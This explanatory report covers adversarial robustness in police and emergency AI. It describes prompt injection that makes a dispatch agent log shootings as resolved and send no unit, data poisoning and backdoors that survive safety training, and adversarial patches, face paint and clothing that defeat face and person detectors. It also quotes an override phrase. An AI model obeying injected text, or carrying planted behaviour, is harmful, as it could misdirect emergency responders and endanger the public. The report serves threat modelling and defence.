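# Adversarial robustness of public-safety AI: threat assumptions, attacks on inputs, and reliability under attack

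## What public-safety AI does and how it can be attacked

Public-safety AI is software that police, fire, ambulance and emergency-alert services use to interpret camera footage, emergency calls, number plates and old case records. Much of it recognises one kind of thing, such as a face or the sound of a gunshot. Newer systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to translate for callers, answer questions about records and draft reports. Some agencies have also connected automatic detection systems to equipment, so that a sensor alert can launch a drone.

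Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct outputs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. It is a pressing concern in policing because much of the data comes from people who would rather the police reached the wrong conclusion.

### The systems in use

Live facial recognition compares the faces passing a camera with a watchlist of photographs of people the police want to find. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, measures how far that list is from the list for each photograph, and alerts an officer when the distance falls below a threshold. The Metropolitan Police mounted such cameras on street furniture in Croydon, south London, for 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026. Its June 2026 announcement, *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, reports 173 arrests and one false alert among more than 470,000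 passers-by. The force planned to have cameras in the West End and Soho by December.

Other camera software tries to describe whole scenes. *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a research prototype, developed with six police agencies, that runs video from patrol robots through a language model that processes images. The nine professionals who assessed it thought it would save them manual work but worried about false alarms and privacy.

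A licence-plate reader photographs each passing vehicle and stores the plate number with the time, the place and the vehicle's make, model and colour. The American company Flock Safety dominates the market, and US roads have more than 100,000 readers, according to The Next Web's *Flock's surveillance cameras are spreading fast across the US* (2026). In Raleigh, North Carolina, the cameras helped police clear 134 cases in 2025, 92 of them by arrest, according to the City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*. Staff there must attach a unique identifier, such as a case, warrant or dispatch number, to every search.

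Police can use a camera network to find a car without knowing its plate number. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) describes the search for a gunman who killed two people at Brown University in December 2025. Providence police had only a tip about a grey Nissan with Florida plates. A search across more than 70 cameras showed that the car had passed 14 times since the start of the month and gave them its plate number.

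Emergency call centres use software to transcribe and translate calls. In June, Motorola Solutions (2026), which sells dispatch software to American agencies, announced a feature that detects a caller's language within seconds and translates speech in both directions. Officers heading to the scene can hear the live call and read a summary or the full transcript, and the same data goes to the agency's operations centre. Lee County, Florida, uses the company's AI tools across its 911 work. The City of Phoenix's *AI-Powered Call Triage Coming to Phoenix PD Non-Emergency Line* describes a conversational system that handles non-emergency calls in 36 languages and has been in use since August 2025.

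Language models are also becoming available to public-safety agencies for work with records. SecurityInfoWatch's *Motorola Solutions to offer Assist Chat to all U.S. public safety agencies* (2025) describes a chat assistant that uses an agency's data, procedures and case history to answer questions, with a free starter edition for every US public-safety agency. *Motorola Solutions Launches Role-Based AI Assist Suites for Public Safety Agencies* (2026) lists a report-writing tool among those that draw on 911 calls, body cameras and radio traffic.

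The systems that come closest to acting without a person are those that launch drones. DroneDJ describes a set-up in which a gunshot detector can launch a drone automatically, sometimes before anyone has called 911, and a plate-reader alert can also trigger a flight. A captain in the Brookhaven police, who fly drones to calls, says the response time is under sixty seconds. More often, a person decides whether to launch. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide for police agencies, describes specialised operators launching drones from a command centre and treats dispatch without human involvement as the next step. Los Angeles police set up a permanent unit in August 2026, and the LAPD's *Drone as First Responder* likewise describes an operator relaying what the drone's camera shows to officers on the road.

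Unlike an automatic drone launch, which follows a fixed rule, a language-model agent reads free text and chooses which software tools to use based on what it reads. *SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) tested such agents on 190 simulated incidents. The agents had mock tools for sending a public alert, dispatching a unit, querying a citizen's record, updating the incident log, looking up past incidents and handing over to a human. An agent in a real control room would need roughly the same tools.

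### One incident, from call to case file

Suppose a city runs all of these systems, and someone calls 911 in Spanish to report shots outside a shop and a red pickup driving off.

The caller supplies the first outside data and controls both the words and the background noise. Software translates the speech, transcribes it, picks out keywords and writes a summary, which the dispatcher and the officers on the road then read. A mistake or a lie at this stage is passed on through later steps, because most people involved in them will work from the summary and never play the recording.

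A gunshot detector may launch a drone. The detector's data comes from any sharp enough bang near a microphone, which could be from a pistol, a firework or a loudspeaker. Once the drone arrives, people in the street control much of what its camera picks up, including their clothes, their faces, and any sign or printed image they hold.

An analyst now searches the plate readers for a red pickup. Each passing driver in effect supplies an entry to that database, and can affect it by covering, altering or swapping a plate. The search may also include other police departments' cameras, so the city depends on equipment maintained by agencies it does not supervise. If there are face-matching cameras nearby, they compare passers-by with watchlist photographs, so both the passers-by and whoever provided the photographs can affect the result.

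When officers arrive, their body cameras record suspects, witnesses and bystanders. A drafting tool combines that footage with the 911 audio into a report, which an officer corrects and files, so the caller's words become part of a police record. Months later, a detective asks the chat assistant about similar shootings, and it retrieves the report. The model handles the text as the agency's own material, and quite possibly the detective does too, although an unknown 911 caller composed part of it.

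Yusuf and colleagues trust the agent and its operator's instructions, but assume that an attacker may have inserted text into caller transcripts, incident reports and even tool results.

### What an attacker can damage, and how

Security engineers classify the harm from an attack as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the information. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data, the model or its outputs without authorization. Availability is the share of time a service works when people need it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups attacks by which of these properties the attacker wants to break, but puts confidentiality under the broader heading of privacy.

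A lot of this damage needs no attack on a model. Gioino reports that police in Florida arrested an officer in August 2026 over more than 700 unauthorised plate-reader searches for his estranged wife's car. Those searches breached confidentiality, but they were made with a valid login and the software worked as its makers intended. The City of Raleigh mentions a security flaw, public since 2025, in about 60 Flock cameras of a type its police do not use for reading plates. Vassilev and colleagues leave weaknesses in the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity and cover only attacks that exploit how models learn from data.

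One family of such attacks alters the input. An image classifier in effect divides all possible images into regions, one for each answer, and the attacker looks for a small change that moves an image into a different region. An input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong answer is called an adversarial example. The NIST taxonomy cites stop signs that models classified as speed-limit signs and people whom a recognition system misidentified because of their glasses. White-box attacks use knowledge of the model's internals. Someone trying to get past a street camera usually lacks that knowledge and is limited to black-box attacks, which don't require it. Researchers still study white-box attacks because they show how well a system withstands the best-informed attacker.

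Prompt injection is specific to language models. A conventional program is supposed to keep its instructions separate from the data it processes, but a language model receives both as one sequence of text, so it can treat a sentence in a transcript as an instruction. An attacker may type instructions directly into the system or plant them in a document that the model retrieves later. In some *SentryBench* scenarios, Yusuf and colleagues took a real emergency transcript and added instructions for the agent to log the incident as resolved and send nobody.

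In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training data or stored records so that a model later gives wrong outputs. The tampering may make the model worse at everything, or it may create a backdoor. To create a backdoor, the attacker adds a chosen pattern to some training examples so that the model learns to associate it with a chosen answer. The model then behaves normally until an input contains the pattern. An attacker can also plant false text in a case file, which requires access to the records the model will use but not to its training.

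Denial-of-service attacks target a system's availability. The simplest kind floods it with calls or network traffic. Vassilev and colleagues also describe energy-latency attacks, in which the attacker submits inputs that require unusual amounts of computation and so slow the model down for everyone else. The attacker only needs to be able to send queries, which anyone with a phone can do by calling an emergency number.

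Attacking a public-safety system differs from misusing a general chatbot, for example by persuading it to explain how to make a weapon. The NIST taxonomy puts that misuse in its own category, misuse enablement, in which the attacker wants to get around the owner's restrictions and use the model's output. In an attack on a public-safety system, the output usually goes to someone else, a dispatcher or an officer, and the harm comes from their acting on it or never receiving it. The techniques still overlap, and *SentryBench* takes some of its attack text from a public collection of jailbreaks, prompts that people wrote to defeat chatbot restrictions.

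### Average case and worst case

The ordinary accuracy of a detector *f* is the share of normal images *x* for which *f(x) = y*, where *y* is the correct label. Its robust accuracy is the share of those images for which *f(x + δ) = y* for every change *δ* the attacker is permitted to make, such as adding a sticker of limited size. Because the attacker may also change nothing, robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, and it can be far lower.

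A detector that is right on 99% of normal images makes about 100 mistakes in 10,000. An agency can tolerate these if they fall at random, but an attacker chooses changes that cause mistakes and needs only one that works on a given image. If every image has such a change within the permitted set, the detector's accuracy is 99% on normal images and zero under attack. More testing on normal images would not reveal this weakness.

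The Croydon figure of one false alert among 470,000 people is an average of this sort, taken over a crowd that mostly had no interest in the camera. It is impressive as evidence about false alerts on an ordinary day, but it gives no separate rate for people who changed their appearance to avoid or provoke a match. The Metropolitan Police announcement also has no count of wanted people who walked past unrecognised. Better accuracy will not necessarily bring better robustness. In slides from 2025, NIST warns organisations that they cannot maximise both at once and have to set priorities for each use.

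Tests under attack generally report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Yusuf and colleagues write it as

ASR = (1 / |A|) × Σ sᵢ

where *A* is the set of attack scenarios that the model actually ran, |*A*| is their number, and *sᵢ* is 1 if attack *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed. A log of the agent's tool calls settles each case. Attacks that a provider's content filter stopped before they reached the model drop out of the sum and out of the denominator, so the rate describes the model on its own and not the whole service around it.

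With no added defence, three of 112 attacks (2.7%) succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. These attacks came from a fixed list, but a real attacker can call repeatedly. If each of 50 attempts had an independent 2.7% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − (1 − 0.027)⁵⁰, or about 75%. Real attempts are not independent. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, may do better with each try, while a dispatcher who notices repeated odd calls may stop them.

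## What it means to assume the model will be targeted

Chan Tsan runs HTX, the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which develops technology for Singapore's police, fire, ambulance, prison and border services. In October 2025 he said the only system HTX would ever deploy was "the one that has survived attempts to destroy it". Chew (2025), in *HTX CE*, also quotes his warning that AI "can be poisoned and manipulated to disastrous effects".

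Assuming that a model will be targeted means little until the agency specifies which attackers it has in mind. Most police systems would survive an attack by a teenager with a phone, but perhaps none would survive one by a foreign intelligence service. The agency specifies the attackers in a threat model, a written statement of who may attack, what they want, what they know and which parts of the system they can reach.

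### From a list of attackers to a list of duties

The agency starts by listing its likely attackers and the aim, knowledge and access of each. It then traces each kind of access through the system to a decision that somebody will act on. For each path, it writes a design requirement that the system must meet even if the attacker does everything their listed knowledge and access allow.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by their access and knowledge. Some attackers can alter the training data, the source code, the model or the inputs it receives in use, while others can only send queries and read the answers. The classification also includes a grey-box attacker, who falls between white-box and black-box attackers and might know a model's architecture but not the numbers it learned in training.

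For a police and emergency service, the result might look like this:

| Attacker | Aim | Likely knowledge | Access | Design duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | Avoid a match, or direct it at someone else | Where the cameras are and roughly what they do | Own face, clothes, vehicle and words | Officers confirm a match by other means before acting on it |
| Hoax caller | Send armed officers to an address, or tie up crews | How call-takers question people | The phone line, as often as they like | A caller's words alone cannot set off an automatic action |
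| Insider | Curiosity, money or revenge | Often the defences themselves | A valid login, or the model files | Narrow permissions, and logs that the insider cannot edit |
| Extortion gang | A ransom | Common flaws in common software | A stolen password or a supplier's connection | Clean copies kept offline, and a manual fallback |
| State | Long-term spying, or a failure at a chosen moment | Possibly everything, including a copy of the model | Suppliers, training data, recruited staff | Checks on where models and data came from, and limits on what a compromised model can do |

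If a language-model agent reads the summary of a call and has a tool for dispatching units, a hoax caller can get a police car sent without anyone approving it. The designer can prevent this by giving the agent that reads calls no dispatch tool, or by making a dispatcher confirm each use of it. Testers can then write any transcript they like and count how often a unit is sent without confirmation. The count should be zero even when the caller has fooled the model completely, which can't be guaranteed if the defence relies on the model to spot the hoax.

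The insider and state rows are based on real cases. The Florida officer who tracked his estranged wife's car needed no technical skill. In February 2026 a state-sponsored espionage group attacked all four of Singapore's major telecoms companies, according to The Straits Times (2026), although it took no sensitive data and did not compromise the core of the 5G network. Attackers also work together. A state can recruit an insider and a gang can buy a password from one, so an agency that rates each row separately will tend to underrate them.

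### Why a defence should work against someone who knows it

Suppose a control room protects its call-summarising model with a filter that deletes sentences containing phrases such as "ignore your instructions". The filter works against callers who don't know about it, but a caller who does can reword the request. If the agency tested the filter only with the standard phrases, it would find that the filter blocked nearly every attack.

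The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher system must remain safe after it falls into enemy hands. Only the key should need to stay secret, because an army can easily change a key. The argument also applies to neural networks. An agency can change a leaked password the same afternoon, but if attackers learn that a model misreads a certain pattern, the agency may have to retrain the model, which takes far longer and may introduce new weaknesses.

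*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a security framework from the American non-profit MITRE, points out that a model's workings can become known through public documents such as academic papers, and that access controls don't remove the risk from insiders. It also describes attackers who use legitimate access to a model to learn how it behaves, or who collect enough information to build a working copy. An attacker with a copy can practise attacks on it in private.

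Defences often look strong when published, then fail as soon as someone tries an attack their inventors did not foresee. Vassilev and colleagues want anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it too, though they admit that this is difficult and slow. Some cryptographic systems can be proved secure under stated conditions, but nobody has comparable proofs for the machine-learning methods in wide use, so a defence that works today may fail against a later attack.

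Secrecy still has some value because it slows attackers down. An agency doesn't need to publish its alert thresholds, but it shouldn't rely on their secrecy when deciding what a model may do.

### An air-gapped police assistant

HTX built Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium with the French company Mistral AI and launched it in late April 2026. Ray, Jawad and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report*, describe a model that accepts text and images and has 123 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They started from Mistral Medium 3.1 and trained it on a further trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with extra coverage of Singapore and the region's languages. They then trained it further on Singapore's laws and policies and on local images. According to Giam (2026), in *Meet Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium*, officers use the model through an internal chatbot called Teammate,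 and Home Team developers call it from their own programs.

The model is air-gapped, meaning it runs on HTX's own computers without access to the open internet. It has no web search or live retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to a model's input before it answers. Its knowledge of Singapore law therefore has to come from its parameters.

This design closes several routes of attack. An attacker can't plant instructions on a web page and wait for Phoenix to read them, or slip a false document into a library that it searches. Strangers can't send it thousands of queries to learn how it behaves. Vassilev and colleagues describe injected instructions that make a model leak private data by requesting a web address with the data written into it. The air gap stops that request from leaving the network. HTX also doesn't depend on an outside company's cloud service to keep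 officers' questions confidential or to stay online.

Officers still have to give the model something to read. Mistral AI's *Mission-focused AI* (2026) lists incident reports, social media and sensor feeds among the material that HTX's models can summarise for them. Strangers write social media posts, and a post that crosses the air gap brings along any instruction its author put in it. Phoenix also reads text in images, so a photographed sign or a scanned letter can carry one too. The model accepts about 131,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a novel, and a hostile sentence could sit deep in a file that no officer has read to the end. (HTX's own tests put the model's vulnerability to prompt injection at 6%.)

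Another HTX system collects text directly from the public. *Why sovereign AI is key to scaling public safety impact* (Giam, 2026) describes R-COP, a chatbot that questions people as they file police reports. Whichever model it runs on, R-COP produces a report based on a stranger's account, and an officer might later ask Phoenix to summarise that report.

The air gap also doesn't protect against poisoned training data from the internet. Some of Phoenix's training data came from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, and anyone can publish a web page. HTX's team blocked unwanted sites, screened out harmful content, discarded incoherent text and removed duplicates. Removing duplicates would hinder an attacker who posted the same passage many times, but a careful attacker could write coherent, inoffensive text that passes the content filters. The technical report describes no check for deliberate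 poisoning.

The team repeated essential material, such as Singapore's legislation, up to four times in the training mix, and repeated highly specialised sets even more. A false passage in this material would have carried several times its normal weight, though official legal texts are presumably much harder to tamper with than an ordinary website. Other AI models wrote part of the later training material by generating questions and answers from official documents, and a filter removed answers that departed from the source. Phoenix also learned to imitate the outputs of a larger model, Mistral Large 3. HTX therefore depends on the integrity of several models that it did not build.

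The most important of these is Mistral Medium 3.1, because Phoenix started out as a copy of it. There is no sign of a problem with that model, but HTX would struggle to rule one out, because engineers can't read billions of parameters the way they can inspect source code line by line. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which planted behaviour persisted through later safety training.

Insiders already have access inside the air gap. An officer with a Teammate account can ask improper questions and carry the answers out on paper. An engineer with access to the model files could damage them or swap in a different version. HTX also has a fixed supply of computing power. In Ray and colleagues' example set-up, four processors serve 64 people at once, each at about 45 tokens a second, and another copy of the model starts when more people connect. Someone with a stolen internal account could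 submit very long documents until the spare processors ran out, and HTX couldn't rent more from a public cloud without giving up the isolation.

Connected applications are the route most likely to widen. Each program that calls Phoenix determines what the model reads and what happens to its answer. A developer who writes a tool to fetch old case files and paste them into the model's input brings back live retrieval and its risks without changing the model. This will be tempting because, when a statute changes, an agency with live retrieval replaces one document, whereas HTX must retrain the model or rely on officers to supply the new text.

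For now, HTX tells officers to treat Phoenix's outputs as drafts, so a successful injection should produce a bad draft that a person has a chance to catch. But HTX also wants agents that carry out multi-step work on their own, and it is exploring Phoenix as a controller for humanoid robots. In either role, an injection could lead directly to an action.

### HTX's invitation to hackers

In the speech, Chan invited security researchers to "come break our systems". They could do so at DEF CON Singapore, held from 28 to 30 April 2026, the first South-East Asian edition of a hacking conference that has met in Las Vegas since 1993. HTX was a partner in the event and ran an area called the Public Safety Village.

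*Hack systems that protect, at DEF CON Singapore's Public Safety Village* (Yap, 2026) describes challenges in which visitors could try to make an AI red-teaming tool (software for finding flaws in other AI systems) perform unsafe actions. They could also attack a robot dog, mobile devices and the software of an autonomous vehicle. Other challenges involved the built-in software of CCTV cameras and drones, AI agents whose hidden instructions visitors tried to extract, a simulated 5G network, and an AI system that monitors network traffic for intruders.

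HTX also held a contest, open only to Singapore citizens and permanent residents, in virtual environments that imitated public-safety systems. HTX gave police chatbots and object detection in surveillance footage as examples of the AI at risk. Phoenix was not among the named targets at the village or in the contest, although HTX unveiled it that month at the trade fair alongside the conference.

HTX appears to have published no account of what the hackers found or what it fixed afterwards. *Inside DEF CON Singapore* (Yap, 2026) describes a crowd trying to cut the robot dog off from its control app and names the contest's winner, a member of Citibank's internal offensive-security team, but lists no flaws.

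The press did report one outcome, for another organisation's machine. Singapore's ST Engineering had put a security patrol robot on display for anyone to hack. A member of its product team told The Straits Times that he had to add vulnerabilities on purpose to give people a chance, and that even then nobody fully succeeded. Elsewhere in the hall, a local consultancy was showing an electric-vehicle charger that it had bought online and hacked in two weeks, well enough to change its voltage. The convention lasted only three days, so a robot that withstood its visitors may still be vulnerable to someone who can work on it for two weeks in a workshop.

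An agency has good reason not to disclose a flaw it hasn't fixed, but it could still publish how many people attacked each system, how long they had, what access they started with, how many serious flaws they found and how quickly the agency fixed them. Jeff Moss, who founded DEF CON, told The Straits Times that the seller of a lock talks only about its qualities, and that buyers value it differently once experts have shown them its weaknesses. HTX let experts test its systems, but the public has only HTX's own account of the results.

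### What official guidance requires

NIST's taxonomy is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave open how an organisation should decide whether a system is safe enough to use. Their most practical suggestion is that designers assume prompt injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. A designer might then divide the work among several models with different permissions, or let the model reach untrusted sources only through a narrow, well-defined interface. Vassilev and colleagues also warn against relying on tests alone, citing a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it.

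Kressel and colleagues offer something closer to a checklist, meant mainly for US federal agencies. They divide a system into its environment, software platform, model and data, and match each threat to entries in NIST's catalogue of security controls. They identify 100 controls that may need special attention when a system includes AI. To prevent a model from being lost or corrupted, for instance, they tell assessors to focus on who has permission to change it. For each threat, they also list what could still go wrong with the controls in place, such as unnoticed tampering or a trusted supplier that doesn't know it has been compromised.

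The US defence department is stricter about suppliers and testing. In its guide to tailoring cybersecurity rules for AI, DoD (2025) tells its organisations to hold suppliers to the same security standards as themselves. It also calls for tests in conditions that represent real operations against an opponent. If testers find a serious flaw that engineers can't fix before deployment, the responsible official must either refuse to authorise the system or give a written justification for authorising it and note the remaining risks.

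The guide covers only systems that the department or its contractors operate, but a police agency could borrow the approach. HTX, for example, would apply its own security standards to Mistral AI. It would also let testers attack Phoenix inside Teammate, with the permissions it has in daily use, because testing a simulated police chatbot would not be an adequate substitute.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. It mentions poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include several police uses and the dispatch of emergency services.

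These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For high-risk AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. Suppliers of police AI in Europe therefore have an extra 16 months before Article 15 binds them. Even then, what counts as "appropriate" will depend on which attackers a supplier expects, so suppliers will still need a threat model.

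### Whether planning for the strongest attacker wastes money

All this costs money, and most people who attack a police system will not be experts. Giovanni Apruzzese and five colleagues raised this objection in the title of a 2023 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Many white-box attacks depend on computing gradients, which measure how a model's output changes with tiny changes to its input.

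The objection can be put as a sum. A defence is worth buying when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where *p₀* is the yearly chance of a successful attack without the defence, *p₁* is the chance with it, *L* is the loss from an attack and *C* is the yearly cost of the defence. Suppose a state has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of sabotaging the base model, at a loss of $50 million. Removing that risk completely would be worth $50,000 a year. Suppose a damaging hoax call has a 10% chance of succeeding, at a loss of $2 million. Merely halving that risk would be worth $100,000. On these invented figures, an agency that spends its budget on the state has neglected the hoax caller.

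Some defences are too expensive for most agencies. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that software behaves as specified, costs so much that other fields use it mainly where regulators require it, as Vassilev and colleagues note. It would also need more research before it could work on today's large models.

The weak point of the calculation is *p₀*, because nobody has good figures for how often people attack police AI, and the chance changes with the attackers' choices. If an agency gives a model the power to dispatch officers, more people will have a reason to attack it. The skill an attack requires is also a poor guide to its likelihood, because expert methods turn into tools that anyone can download. Vassilev and colleagues mention free software for poisoning image data. Its makers intended it for artists protecting their copyright, but malicious users could misuse it.

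An organisation can plan for the strongest attacker without adopting every defence against that attacker. DoD lets its organisations set their own tolerance for risk and choose controls that are feasible for the mission, but they may not accept "unmanageable risks" and must record any departures from the standard set of controls. Similarly, pre-deployment testing can't rule out every attack, but it can make attacks hard enough that most people give up.

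Limiting what a model can do is usually the best value. Removing the dispatch tool from an agent that reads calls is somewhat inconvenient but costs very little money. It protects against hoax callers, hostile states and honest transcription errors, and nobody has to estimate how likely any of them are. The objection applies much more strongly to expensive attempts to harden the model itself. HTX could reasonably decide that it can't afford a full search of Mistral's parameters for hidden behaviour, and still require an officer's approval before any program built on Phoenix acts.

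## Altered images: attacks on cameras and the defences against them

Most of what researchers know about protecting models from attack comes from image recognition, where they have been developing attacks and defences for more than a decade. Many of these attacks require access to the image file. A suspect in the street can change only what is in front of the camera, so a police force needs to know which attacks work under that limit and whether any of them works better than wearing a balaclava.

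### Why small changes mislead a model

To a model, a black-and-white photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The simplest possible person detector multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and reports a person if the total is above zero:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most *e*. To lower the score as far as possible, they darken every pixel that has a positive weight and brighten every pixel that has a negative one. The score then falls by

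e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the 10,000 weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, their absolute values add up to 100, and with *e* = 0.03 the score falls by 3. A change of 0.03 is about eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, which most people wouldn't notice. If the score measures log-odds, as it often does, a fall of 3 lowers the detector's estimated probability that a person is present from 95% to 49%.

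Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on the total score, because it raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others. If every weight is 0.01 in size, random changes of 0.03 up or down typically shift the total by about 0.03, a hundredth of the shift the attacker causes. A detector can therefore work for years despite grain and drizzle and still fail against someone who knows which way to change each pixel.

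Neural networks are not linear, but Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, cite Ian Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that they behave almost linearly when the input has very many dimensions. In place of fixed weights, the attacker uses the gradient, which gives a slope for each pixel. The fast gradient sign method uses it once:

x′ = x − e × sign(∇ₓ s(x))

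Here "sign" keeps only the direction of the slope at each pixel. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the slopes after each one, because they change as the image does. The Carlini and Wagner attack instead searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. In *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, Radanliev, Santos and Maple use the fast gradient and Carlini and Wagner methods as baselines that a robust model should at least withstand.

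### From pixels to printed patterns

Changing every pixel is no help to someone standing in front of a police camera. RAND, the American research organisation, considers it unlikely that an adversary could inject noise directly into a remote sensor. (Anyone who could would probably do better to replay yesterday's footage.)

T. B. Brown and colleagues offered a way round this in 2017 with the adversarial patch, a sticker with a colourful pattern. The attacker gives up on hiding the change and confines it to one area, where each pixel can take any colour that a printer can produce. The pattern must then work from viewpoints that the attacker can't predict. To find one, the attacker simulates many views and looks for the pattern *p* that achieves

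min over p of the average over t of s(A(x, p, t))

where *A* places the pattern in the image *x*, and *t* is a random combination of angle, size and lighting. A pattern that works perfectly from one spot loses to one that works fairly well from many. Attackers usually also penalise sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels, which printing and distance tend to blur.

Simulations do not fully reproduce conditions on the street. Saukh, of Graz University of Technology, and colleagues tested printed patches against YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and found that the effect depended notably on the patches' size, position, rotation, brightness and hue. A camera can also pick up written words that a language model then treats as instructions, but that attack works differently and has its own section.

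### Attacking a model from the outside

Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, which police suppliers rarely publish. An attacker can instead design the pattern on another model and try it on the supplier's, a method called transfer. This often works because models trained on similar photographs for the same task tend to rely on similar features.

In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) designed camouflage clothing to hide its wearer from one detector, YOLOv8. In simulation, the same clothing hid the wearer from three other detectors in 63%, 76% and 97% of images. They highlighted these three results from a comparison of ten detectors, so an attacker who doesn't know which detector a camera uses should expect a lower success rate.

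Attackers can also use a model's outputs to refine an attack. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, built a grey forehead patch by adding random blobs and keeping whichever one most reduced the similarity between two photographs of the same person. The method needed no gradients but took 10,000 to 20,000 queries. Microsoft's free face-recognition service allows 20 queries a minute, so 10,000 would take more than eight hours. A live police camera gives passers-by no scores, so an attacker would have to search on a copy of the model and rely on the patch also working against the police system.

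### Faces

Kaznacheev and colleagues printed their patch and filmed ten people wearing it as they walked towards a camera. Face-recognition software then searched for each face in a public photo collection, to which the team had added ten pictures of each participant. ArcFace, which they had queried when designing the patch, picked the wrong person in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet, which they had not used in the design, was wrong in 92% to 99%.

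Much of this transfer reflects the weakness of the second model, FaceNet. In the team's digital tests, a strip of somebody else's forehead defeated FaceNet in 64% to 68% of cases, against about 6% for ArcFace. ArcFace also still picked the right person in about a third of frames. A live system may get many frames of each passer-by, and one good match could be enough to alert an officer.

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with face paint. They optimised stripes and chevrons to confuse face-matching models in general, painted them on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs. Ten models had to recognise that two photographs showed the same person. Average accuracy fell from 99.5% with bare faces to 80.2% with the best pattern, while a random pattern cut it only to 94.9%. Five of the ten models stayed above 90%.

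Simulation had led the team to expect a much larger effect. When they used an image generator to add the best pattern to existing photographs, average accuracy fell to 26%. The ranking of the patterns held up on real skin, but most of the effect disappeared. Paint did lower the models' similarity scores, though often not enough to bring them below the threshold for a match. Several volunteers couldn't unlock their phones with the paint on, perhaps because phone makers set a stricter threshold. A police force that sets a strict threshold to avoid false alerts would presumably also make evasion easier.

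Unlike those two teams, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) attacked a commercial product in *From Pixels to Reality*, a face-recognition camera of the kind that controls a door. They designed patterns using three open models and showed them on a phone held near the mouth. Over 125 trials with five volunteers, the best version stopped the camera from identifying the person 56% of the time. Patterns from three older attacks did so 24% to 28% of the time. A plain black or white screen had no such effect, so the failures weren't simply due to the phone covering too much of the face. The team told the manufacturer about the attack.

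*Ghost Attack* (2026) describes using Pepper's ghost, a Victorian stage illusion, to reflect an image into the space between the face and the camera instead of placing a pattern on the face. The paper reports high success against five open-source models with a device built from consumer electronics. The attack also got past software that looks for masks and blended photographs. It seems unlikely that anyone would carry such a device through Croydon, but someone might use one at an unattended passport gate.

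### People and weapons

A system has to detect a person before it can track an intruder or follow a suspect from a drone. Clothing gives an attacker much more room for a pattern that defeats detection than a forehead does. Wang and colleagues printed adversarial camouflage on a shirt and trousers, and it hid the wearer from the detector in more than 90% of images at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

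Results by distance come only from simulation, where the attack's success rate fell from 96% at 3 metres to 61% at 9 metres. At 9 metres, random camouflage also succeeded 32% of the time, because a small figure is harder to detect. The optimised pattern therefore added about 29 percentage points at that distance, and many street cameras film people from farther away.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, dressed two actors in adversarial clothes and filmed them turning in a circle 4 metres from the camera. An undefended detector missed them in 96% of frames. When they walked towards and away from the camera, it missed them 99% of the time on average.

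A person watching the screen would have seen the actors clearly, and tracking software might have too. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, argue that an attack's success on single frames is a poor guide to its success against real systems, which link detections over time and may combine several sensors. If a detector misses someone in 90% of frames, a ten-second clip at ten frames a second still contains ten detections. A tracker may join those into a path or discard them as noise. The error can also get worse over time if the tracker confuses two people and attaches one person's history to the other.

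Thermal cameras are also an obstacle for attackers, because a printed pattern doesn't change body heat. Researchers have developed heated clothing that attacks visible-light and thermal cameras at the same time, and the wearer can switch it on when needed. A camera test done with the clothing switched off would not reveal the attack.

There is much less evidence for weapons, and no published study appears to have measured the effect of an adversarial pattern on a detector that looks for guns in street-camera footage. A person can already hide a pistol from such a camera by keeping it in a pocket, and the detectors struggle even without an attack. *CCTV-Gun* (2023), a benchmark built from surveillance images, describes handgun detection as much harder than ordinary object detection, partly because its crime videos measure only 320 by 240 pixels.

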